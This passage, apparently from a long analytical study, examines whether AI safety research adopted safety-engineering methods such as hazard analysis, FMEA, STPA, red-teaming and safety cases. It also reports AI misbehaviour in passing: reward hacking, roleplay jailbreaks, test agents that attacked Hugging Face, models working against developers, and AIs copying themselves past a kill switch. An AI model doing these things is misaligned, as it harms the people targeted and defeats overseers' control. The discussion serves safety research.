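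The objection is that an attacker finds failures one at a time, while a hazard analyst derives them from a description of the system. Suppose the hospital asks testers to attack its model for ranking patients. They might discover that a patient who exaggerates gets seen sooner. They would be less likely to report that nurses see no ranking when the network goes down, because that failure doesn't come from attacking the model. An analyst who goes through the system function by function will eventually reach that failure. If she leaves its row in her table empty, a reviewer can see the gap, whereas a list of successful attacks doesn't show what the testers missed.

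Anthropic's exercise illustrates this. The models had learned partly from computer code, but none of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues examined asked for malicious software. They could identify this gap because they were reasoning from a description of the system, in this case their knowledge of its training data. The attacks alone would not have revealed it. Nor would they have revealed that the dataset lacked "roleplay attacks", in which a user asks the assistant to play a villain. Anthropic's staff knew these were missing only because they had tried them separately.

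Defenders of red-teaming can answer that hazard lists also have gaps, and that an attacker might stumble on something the analyst left out, such as the office robot's reward hacking. Testing can also give some indication of how much it missed. Suppose two teams attack a model independently. The first finds 20 kinds of failure and the second finds 15, 10 of which the first also found. The first team has therefore found two thirds of the kinds the second team found. If it has also found two thirds of all kinds, there are about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

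Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The calculation assumes that every kind of failure is about equally easy to find, which is doubtful here. If two groups of crowdworkers never thought to ask for code, they would still find many of the same other failures, and the estimate of undiscovered failures would be too low.

So a weaker form of the objection holds. Red-teaming is a good way to discover hazards and check controls, but it can't show that the search was complete. It works better when testers start from a list of possible hazards. Ahmad and colleagues recommend something similar. They want each area of testing to begin with a hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Anyone who answered that question systematically for a whole product would have done much of a hazard analysis.

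Red-teaming affects P2 because AI researchers adopted the procedure along with the word, which they did not do with "fail-safe" or "containment". They took both the word and the procedure from the military and computer security, though. The exercises are therefore evidence against the general accusation that the field borrowed only language, but only weak evidence that it used safety engineering's methods.

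If red-teaming counts as a method, the work at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI belongs at level 4, and Redwood's belongs at level 3 because its story filter was a simplified stand-in for a dangerous system. OpenAI's repair to DALL·E 2 comes closest to level 5, but there is no public evidence that a rule required it.

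## Whether the gap was noticed at the time or only in hindsight

Most work by the alignment community and the AI companies before 2023 used safety engineering's methods partially or not at all, though the 2016 fault tree and the Codex hazard analysis are exceptions. A defender of the field could accept this but object that the criticism depends on hindsight, because later writers judge earlier researchers by a standard that became prominent only with the frontier safety frameworks. The defender could add that these writers remember famous texts such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and overlook obscure ones such as the fault tree.

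The charge of hindsight would be convincing if nobody had complained about the gap before 2023, or if researchers had been using the methods and later writers had forgotten. Complaints from insiders at the time would count against it because, even if they were wrong about what colleagues were doing, they would show that the standard already existed.

### Complaints made before 2023

| Date | Who complained | Position | Complaint |
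|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Ladkin | System-safety specialist | "AI safety" might have nothing to do with safety as engineers understand it |
| 2020 | Raji and colleagues | Mostly Google staff | They knew of no FMEA of ethical risks in a large AI product |
| March 2021 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI researcher worried about existential risk | People who shared his worry had rejected other fields' best practices |
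| January 2022 | Dobbe | Academic working on system safety | AI research and policy had yet to absorb the lessons of system safety |
| June 2022 | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Alignment community | Work on AI risk relied on "inchoate hazard analysis" |
| October 2022 | Rismani and colleagues | Accountability community, including Google staff | Companies' ways of managing social and ethical risks were disjointed |
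| December 2022 | Achiam | As above | Almost nobody in alignment wanted to write a specification |

All of these complaints came before the first frontier safety framework, so the standard was not invented in September 2023. But few came from people concerned with existential risk, and the first of those is from 2021, so the charge of hindsight is stronger for 2016 to 2020. An alignment researcher in 2018 was unlikely to read Ladkin's mailing list for system-safety specialists. There may have been earlier complaints on the forums or inside companies, where they would be hard to find now.

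### Achiam's testimony

Joshua Achiam knew the research he was criticising. He specialised in safe exploration, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, according to Lü Qian's Chinese-language report *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Announces His Departure* (2026). Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that he led the team from September 2024 until the company disbanded it in early 2026 and made him "chief futurist". In July 2026 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI.

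On 14 March 2021, Achiam wrote on Twitter that he considered himself "one of the x-risk people", though most of them would reject his view of how to prevent the risk. He described their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" as one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, collected this and other dated posts in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. Achiam checked a draft for major errors, so the wording is fairly reliable.

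Achiam said researchers should instead routinely find hazards, rank them and make the analysis legible to others, which is close to a definition of hazard analysis. Steven Byrnes quoted the passage in a later reply but replaced this sentence with an ellipsis.

But Achiam took part in such work himself. About four months after his post, OpenAI published the first findings from its analysis of Codex, and he was a co-author of the full paper in 2022. If "wholesale" means that nobody concerned with existential risk used these practices, his work is a counterexample. However, he was already complaining that such work was rare, so his part in one example does little to show that it was common. He was still complaining on 31 December 2022, five months after the paper came out, when he wrote that "almost no one" in AGI alignment was saying that the field had to sit down and write a specification.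 He thought this might be the most important thing the field could do, and he had in mind hundreds of pages describing how a system should behave in various applications and how much error was acceptable.

By 10 December 2023 he thought this had changed within a year, and he was glad that alignment researchers were now discussing specifications. This fits the date the common account gives for the change quite well, although discussing specifications is much less than writing them.

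Achiam's criticism also depended on his view of the danger. He put the probability of everyone dying within ten years at about one in a million, and in April 2023 he called a very rapid takeoff in AI abilities extremely unlikely. Someone who expects gradual progress and survivable mistakes has good reason to think, as Achiam did, that ordinary engineering practices will be enough. Mowshowitz expects far worse dangers and thinks the same practices are necessary but not sufficient, though he allows that they might reveal a problem serious enough to make developers stop.

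In another thread, Achiam argued that developers should study the specific decisions an AI would make. For financial decisions, for example, they should ask how to prevent enormous losses and how to limit the resources the AI could devote to its own retraining. He thought broad questions like how to detect power-seeking were useless by comparison. Mowshowitz objected that this approach assumes separate AIs for well-defined tasks, whereas customers want general agents that can take on vague ones. Achiam's approach is easier to apply to Codex than to the agents Mowshowitz had in mind.

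### High standards without a procedure

Alignment researchers had also thought about how organisations should work. In November 2017 an AI researcher asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would need. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, listed trustworthy command, the ability to keep research secret, operational security, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" and sufficient resources. He described several grades of performance on each, from "token" upwards. Three of the six give an idea of the standard:

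| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Staff pass checks like those for government clearance, and the AGI runs on a guarded server with no outside connection |
| Trustworthy command | Control does not lie with people who oppose aligning AGI at all | The whole board understands the danger and would let technical leaders prepare to erase the disks |
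| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI does not automatically do what they want | An expert who can devise new safety measures leads the work, and the project writes down its assumptions and monitors whether they are true |

Some of this is concrete enough that two inspectors would probably agree on it, such as whether there were guards in the server room. Yudkowsky also explained why secrecy and security had to be so strict. He expected that a project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could align it well enough to prevent other projects from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. This gives a hazard, its cause, its effect and some controls, much like one row of a hazard table. But the system was imaginary, and he did not set out a way to find other hazards.

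The requirement to write down and monitor assumptions is even closer to safety engineering, and resembles part of an assurance case. But Yudkowsky did not explain how a project should find its assumptions or what it should do when one turned out to be false.

He doubted that anyone could write such instructions. He did not believe that a brilliant programmer with "ordinary paranoia" could succeed by following a written scheme for alignment, because some of its ideas would turn out to be wrong or missing, and somebody would have to notice in time. He also thought that a new project could acquire the right mindset only by trusting him or Nate Soares, or possibly Paul Christiano. He called the lack of "person-independent instructions" the real difficulty. Engineers write procedures largely so that safety does not depend on a particular expert.

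Yudkowsky's grades could still be unfavourable. He judged that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had got beyond the lowest part of the scale for alignment mindset. But an assessor who didn't share his understanding of the problem could not easily repeat that judgement. *Six Dimensions* therefore belongs at level 2, though its security measures, which come from security rather than safety engineering, are close to a checklist. Yudkowsky advised anyone who wanted to attempt the task without him to start with a brilliant computer security researcher.

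*Six Dimensions* gives the hindsight charge some support, because it shows that alignment researchers were interested in the organisation around the machine as well as the machine itself. A critic who had read only *Concrete Problems* might not realise this. A background note at the top of *Six Dimensions* also gives a reason for leaving older approaches behind, which is that AGI needs a "new playbook". The note compares people who keep an obsolete approach with Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general of the First World War who lost hundreds of thousands of men in frontal assaults on trenches protected by barbed wire.

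Similarly, in its introduction to AGI safety engineering, MIRI gave reasons to doubt that AGI's safety problems were just an extension of narrower AI's. These passages make Achiam's word "rejection" more plausible, since some alignment researchers had considered existing approaches and thought them inadequate. But neither shows that they had tried a hazard analysis and found it useless.

### Byrnes accepts the description and disputes the blame

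The fullest reply to Achiam is Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, written while Achiam was head of mission alignment. Byrnes has worked full-time on AGI safety since 2021. He previously spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. He did early design work there rather than high-reliability engineering, in which he does not claim expertise.

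He says his colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including how those parts might fail. They then tested it under vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures, and compared the measurements with the predictions. If a device passed a test but behaved differently from the prediction, they had found something they did not understand.

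He then argues that nobody could do this for an open-ended agent. Suppose a company wants an AGI to earn $250 billion as Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative business. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must report and how much error is acceptable. But nobody could specify the AGI's actions in advance, because it would be valuable for doing things that nobody had thought of.

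Byrnes still thinks the practices are necessary. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, because nobody could go and repair it. He thinks AGIs will similarly have to behave well the first time they have an opportunity to take power permanently. He considers the task "hopeless" without practices like those of his former colleagues, and "very difficult" with them.

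Given these two arguments, he suggests that a specification might describe an AGI's motivation or disposition instead of its actions, but he doesn't know how to write or test one. He adds that AI companies lack the culture and the time for such work, and generally don't even want to do it. He therefore thinks Achiam should criticize OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI, not the people worried about extinction.

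This defence is weak for the years before 2023 because it concerns a machine nobody had built. The Codex team had no complete specification of Codex either, but still analysed its hazards. Byrnes explains well why a writer on superintelligence had no use for a sensor's specification, but he doesn't explain why a company could not analyse the hazards of its other products as OpenAI did for Codex. He is also writing years later, so his essay is evidence of how the choice can be defended now, not of why people made it in 2016.

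### Objections from readers

Some of Byrnes's readers thought he had asked too much of a specification. One argued that developers need only say what the AGI must not do, and that the law already provides a long list. Byrnes had considered this, and his reasoning was that an AGI following only the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is, while one that reliably follows the spirit would need only the instruction not to do bad things. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI will follow either the letter or the spirit.

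A more difficult objection came from a reader who recommended Leveson's methods, including STPA. Engineers using these methods specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, so they need not describe everything a system should do. For instance, if lightning would destroy a machine, they design it so that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. Byrnes's answer about loopholes still partly applies, because a very intelligent AI, unlike a thunderstorm, might look for a way around the design. But an STPA of an AI project would also cover the company's managers and the regulator. It could show that nobody had the authority to stop a launch, or that test results reached managers too late, even if nobody could understand the AI itself.

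Byrnes's essay is about high-reliability engineering, which is narrower than safety engineering. His conclusion that a specification is impossible does not rule out system safety, a field whose founders insisted that reliability and safety are different.

Another reader suggested making AI systems highly reliable at narrow tasks, and compared this with designing a safe vehicle without first solving every problem that traffic causes. Byrnes replied that this would be like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. The car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on the track and still fail on the road. He thinks language models can be reliable in familiar situations but are not robust in strange ones, since users have been able to trick every one so far into breaking its rules.

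He gives the same answer to people who expect gradual progress to make trial and error safe. If a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, first testing one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth does not make the full-sized explosion safe.

Two readers proposed borrowing simpler engineering ideas, including redundancy. If 99.9 per cent of an AI's copies behave well, developers could combine them as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose three copies check each dangerous request and each misses 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three miss only 1 in a billion. But copies of the same model may share a blind spot, in which case all three may miss the same 1 in 1,000 and the extra copies add no protection. The proposal therefore assumes independent failures, as defence in depth does.

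The other idea was a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very reliable, because it is far simpler than the AI it controls. They would still need to know when to use it, and it would not stop an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

Another reader commented that, for products such as ChatGPT, much of a company's safety work consists of writing a long specification of how the model should respond to requests for bioweapons, medical advice and so on. The reader agreed with Byrnes about AGI but thought this work explained why his argument could seem counterintuitive. His argument is also a poor excuse for companies that were selling chatbots and code assistants, because it was evidently possible to write a specification for those products.

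### Complaints since the frameworks

The complaint was still being made in 2026, when a practising systems safety engineer who is also concerned about existential risk told the effective altruism community that the two fields were drifting further apart. The engineer knew of nobody using system safety in AI safety in any meaningful way, and had met serious scepticism in conversations with AI organisations. The engineer blamed both sides, saying that many safety professionals underestimated how new alignment problems were and that some AI researchers dismissed a whole body of knowledge because it would not transfer unchanged.

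This is one engineer's impression, and it is too sweeping for 2026, since researchers had by then been publishing templates for frontier safety cases for about two years. It is also not direct evidence about 2016 to 2022. But the engineer compared a company's responsible scaling policy with a nuclear reactor approved on the word of the team that had tested it. This critic did not think the frameworks met the standard, which weakens the idea that critics took their standard from the frameworks.

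### The case that critics exaggerate the gap

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* comes closest to a retrospective defence of the field. According to the article, published research on AI safety has grown steadily since 2016, and a very small fraction of it is explicitly about extinction. About two thirds of the papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk. The article likens this pattern to the history of aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, each of which developed its own specialised science.

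AI safety research before 2023 included hundreds of experimental papers, so a critic who quotes only Yudkowsky and Bostrom to show that the field was mostly speculation about superintelligence has chosen a poor sample. The comparison with older engineering fields is also reasonable, since engineers in those fields had to invent and test safeguards before relying on them.

It is a weaker reply to P2, which is about methods, because a field can produce many safeguards without doing a hazard analysis of any product.

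The article's findings also resemble those of the review in *AI Safety for Everyone*, so the two should probably not count as independent evidence.

The charge that later critics forgot earlier work is partly right. Neither Khlaaf's examples of adapted safety techniques nor Jackson and colleagues' references include the 2016 fault tree, and a critic who wrote that the field had never attempted such an analysis would be wrong. But the forgotten work so far amounts to very little: a fault tree for an imaginary system, a few sequels, and some organisational standards that their author thought nobody could turn into instructions. The Codex analysis is a better counterexample, but Khlaaf had not forgotten it, because she led it.

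## Whether the gap was a matter of timing

OpenAI's team analysed the hazards of Codex in the same year that the company first offered it to users. That is what one would expect if AI safety researchers had been short of systems to analyse, and not of interest in analysing them. The timing explanation extends this to the whole field:

1. A hazard analysis needs a system that people are using or are about to use.
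2. General-purpose AI models, the closest thing to the systems the alignment community worried about, reached users only from about 2020, when OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3.
3. Once the models had users, the methods followed.

On this account, P2 is true, but P3, the claim that the field could have applied the methods, is false for most of the period. The account implies that researchers in 2016 did nothing wrong and that the 2023 frameworks arrived more or less on time.

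The claim that the methods "followed" products needs a time limit, because otherwise even a method that arrives in 2050 would fit it. The explanation becomes testable if it predicts that the methods appear together with products, are absent where no system exists, and spread fast once products are common.

### Products without analyses

Codex fits the prediction that safety engineering's methods appear with products, but OpenAI's other products fit it less well, since the company does not seem to have published a comparable table of hazards for GPT-3, DALL·E 2 or GPT-4.

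A larger difficulty is that AI products are much older than GPT-3. Google launched its translation service in 2006, yet in January 2020 the mostly Google team that designed an internal audit knew of no FMEA of ethical risks in a large AI product. People who wrote about superintelligence can fairly reply that the alignment community never had much interest in translation, but P2 also covers the companies' product-safety staff, who were responsible for such products.

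*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an older product with a hazard that an ordinary method might have revealed. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance.) A health-care model chose patients for extra care, using the cost of their treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the US spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias and still missed this. An FMEA would have had a row for "ranks a very ill patient too low" and a column for causes, and somebody filling in that column might have thought of patients who are ill but have had little treatment. The model had users and a well-defined purpose, though it did not come from one of the companies that P2 covers.

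Engineers of self-driving cars were publishing STPA papers on learning systems as early as 2015, when the cars were still prototypes.

### Analyses without a system

Strictly read, the prediction that methods are absent where no system exists is false, because Barrett and Baum drew their fault tree in 2016 for a machine nobody had built. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett list several other attempts in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. Barrett and Baum also used an event tree, which starts from one event and branches forward into its possible consequences. In 2021 Cremer and Whittlestone mapped causes and effects to find warning signs of AI powerful enough to transform society. In 2022 Chin studied the release of a harmful system using a "bow tie", a diagram with the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls on the lines between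 them.

A looser version of the prediction is that people without a system can illustrate a method but cannot complete it. This is true only because level 4 requires a real system by definition, so it doesn't support the timing explanation. That explanation still has to account for how few people tried. A fault tree for an imagined machine requires little more than a scenario, and the alignment community had plenty of scenarios.

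Analysis can also begin before a product is finished. An analyst needs a design to work from, and an AI company has one before it starts to train a model.

### What spread after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and general-purpose models soon had many millions of users. If the timing explanation is right, the methods should then have spread quickly. Company safety frameworks did spread quickly. Anthropic published its policy less than ten months later. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reports that by September 2024 three companies had published relatively detailed frameworks and sixteen had announced plans to establish frameworks in a similar spirit. Its author had helped develop if-then commitments and was encouraging companies to adopt them, but these numbers are easy to check.

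The frameworks have decision rules, which much of the earlier work lacked. But somebody has to choose the dangerous capabilities before applying the rules, so the rules are not a procedure for finding hazards.

Safety cases spread more slowly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their systems were safe enough. Seventeen months later, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate about them "nascent".

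On 28 September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

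Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT Home's Chinese-language report *OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but thought that a company could follow them all and still lack a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

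OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. It also says that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and from there to public release. This is level 5 if a bad review can stop a model, but so far the only evidence is the company's own account.

Some outside checking had begun two days earlier, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. One, Apollo Research, planned to test four claims, including that training had not given models an incentive to work against their developers and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. An engineer could use these as sub-claims in an assurance case. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz objected that the assessors had less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.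 Kumari wrote in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most testing that month still took place inside the companies.

The prediction of fast spread is therefore right about frameworks. It is less accurate for safety cases, which OpenAI adopted about six years after GPT-3 and four years after ChatGPT.

### An accident in July 2026

The dates in 2026 also suggest a different cause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and tightened its rules. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they are expected to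 pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

By then, general-purpose models had been in wide public use for more than three years. The new developments were the accident and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. That evidence would fit a revised timing explanation, in which people adopt the methods in response to dangerous systems rather than popular ones. The accident fits an explanation based on incentives.

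At least one change came without an accident before it. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and first author on *Concrete Problems*, announced that the company would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay. He also wanted the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run. But Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier, which gave him a reason to present the decision as foresight.

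### Lessons still unlearned

Kroll and colleagues thought in 2026 that AI companies had learned little from older industries. In past disasters they found organisations that misjudged risks, rewarded growth over safety, were always rushed, suppressed bad news, assumed that safe components make a safe system, and blamed the operators afterwards. They saw the same habits in AI companies, for example when a safety review cannot veto a release.

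One of their cases shows that adopting a method is not enough if an organization doesn't act on the results. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors fled.

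The paper describes such mechanisms better than it measures them. Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters, so the paper leaves out organisations that had the same habits but no disaster. They also did not survey AI companies to find out how common the habits are. They reject the study of risks from hypothetical future AI, so they were unlikely to give the alignment community much credit for progress.

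### How long other industries took

Even six years would not be slow by the standards of other industries.

| Industry | Early use | Method | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ballistic missiles | Atlas enters service, 1959 | First system safety specification, 1962 | 3 |
| US nuclear power | Shippingport power station, 1957 | Fault trees on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 18 |
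| British offshore oil | First North Sea oil, 1975 | Compulsory safety cases, 1992 | 17 |
| General-purpose AI | GPT-3, 2020 | Hazard analysis of Codex, 2021 | 1 |
| General-purpose AI | GPT-3, 2020 | First frontier safety framework, 2023 | 3 |

The table's comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI. The British offshore rules were law, whereas OpenAI analysed Codex and Anthropic wrote its policy voluntarily. Nuclear engineers also could not have used fault trees in 1957, because nobody had invented them, while AI companies could borrow methods that were already half a century old.

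Offshore oil is the closer comparison, because it too could have borrowed an existing safety method. Regulations from 1984 required operators of hazardous chemical plants on land in Britain to submit safety reports, but operators of oil platforms had no equivalent duty. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform, which had been producing oil since 1976, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 and recommended a similar requirement for platforms, called a safety case, which the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations introduced in 1992. Offshore oil adopted the method only after the disaster and a new law, although it had existed for at least four years before the platform was destroyed.

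It doesn't always take a disaster for an industry to start using safety methods. The Reactor Safety Study came out four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. But Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", and add that it often takes a disaster to make an industry adopt and enforce such practices.

These lags are good evidence against the claim that AI companies were unusually slow. They give much less support to the timing explanation, because the offshore industry lagged even though it had plenty of platforms to analyse.

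### Moving the cut-off to August 2023

The verdict on P2 might depend on the cutoff at the end of 2022. Four works from January to August 2023 are the most likely to change it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Tabassi's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) on 26 January. *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces the framework to an order from Congress in a 2020 act. NIST began work on it in 2021, so it was not a reaction to ChatGPT. MeriTalk reported that NIST's director described the framework as voluntary. Kroll and colleagues add that it avoids prescribing anything, so an organisation has to do a lot of interpretation before applying it.

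*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, May 2023) reported a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 people approached, 51 responded to 50 statements about what the companies should do. Some 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94 per cent that they should do so before training one. Those who replied may have been keener on such measures than those who didn't. Schuett and colleagues wrote that best practices had "not yet emerged", which supports P2. More than three years later, OpenAI called for documentation before a training run continues.

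The other two works appeared that summer. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classified risks from AI to society. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the classification depends on whether anyone intended the harm. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and explained how an AI company could use each. They strongly recommended risk matrices, grids like the one for Codex, and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' forecasts. They expected professionals in other industries to find all ten techniques obvious. They assumed some AI companies already used some of them, but expected gaps.

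None of the four works reports a completed analysis of a real system, so none gets above level 3, and the verdict on P2 stays the same. An earlier cut-off would matter more, because stopping at the end of 2020 would remove the Codex analysis and the red-teaming of 2022, leaving little at level 4 except datasheets, model cards and the AI Incident Database. Most of the evidence against P2 comes from the last two years of the period, which favours the timing explanation.

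### Three rival explanations

Poor fit, lack of incentive and separate communities could each have caused the same late start. If one of them was the cause, we should expect AI safety to adopt the methods for a different reason than if the cause was timing.

| Explanation | What should bring the methods in | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A system with users | Old products that nobody analysed |
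| Poor fit | A narrower product or an adapted method | A useful analysis of a general-purpose model by ordinary methods |
| Lack of incentive | An accident, a law or a demanding customer | Thorough analyses that nobody required |
| Separate communities | Staff who know safety engineering | Companies with such staff and still no analyses |

Koessler and Schuett provide some support for the view that safety engineering's methods fit AI poorly. They left out techniques designed for hardware reliability, and thought that fault trees and event trees alone might be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI said that rigorous safety cases were difficult to write because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability, and Byrnes made a similar argument about open-ended agents. Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is so exceptional, but one of their open questions is whether Leveson's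 accident model will work for AI systems. The best evidence for poor fit would be a serious attempt that failed, which companies that never tried can't provide.

Kroll and colleagues' best argument that AI is not exceptional is also the best evidence that incentives matter. Large technology companies keep complicated, constantly changing services running through a discipline called site reliability engineering, which Google staff described in a 2016 textbook. Its main tool is the "error budget". A service with a target of 99.9 per cent availability is allowed about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, new features have to wait. Managers can often overrule this, but they must then go through a formal review of what happened.

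This is the kind of binding rule that level 5 requires, and at least one company in P2's population had it years before GPT-3. The company loses money when its service goes down, whereas the harm from a biased model may fall on a patient or a stranger. But minutes of downtime are far easier to count than harms, so a defender of poor fit can cite the same example.

Law is another incentive. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how the company's practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI named the management standard ISO 42001 as one of the influences on its approach. The main counterevidence is the Codex analysis, which no law or accident seems to have forced OpenAI to do.

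The table fits the idea of separate communities better, since Khlaaf, a safety engineer, led the work on it and no similar table appeared after she left. But that is one person at one company, and Google is a counterexample. Andrew Smart co-wrote Google's 2020 proposal for audits using FMEA, the 2022 interview study and *Unsafe at any AUC*. So for six years the company employed somebody who knew the methods well, yet there is little public evidence that it made them routine.

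A company that sells one AI product in a regulated market and another in an unregulated one would provide a better test. Both products should get a hazard analysis at about the same age if timing matters more, while the regulated one should get it at a younger age if incentives do. The eight interviews by Martelaro and colleagues point towards incentives, since formal processes were most common in regulated industries. But products in those industries also tend to have narrower uses and more safety engineers working on them, so the interviews cannot separate the three rival explanations.
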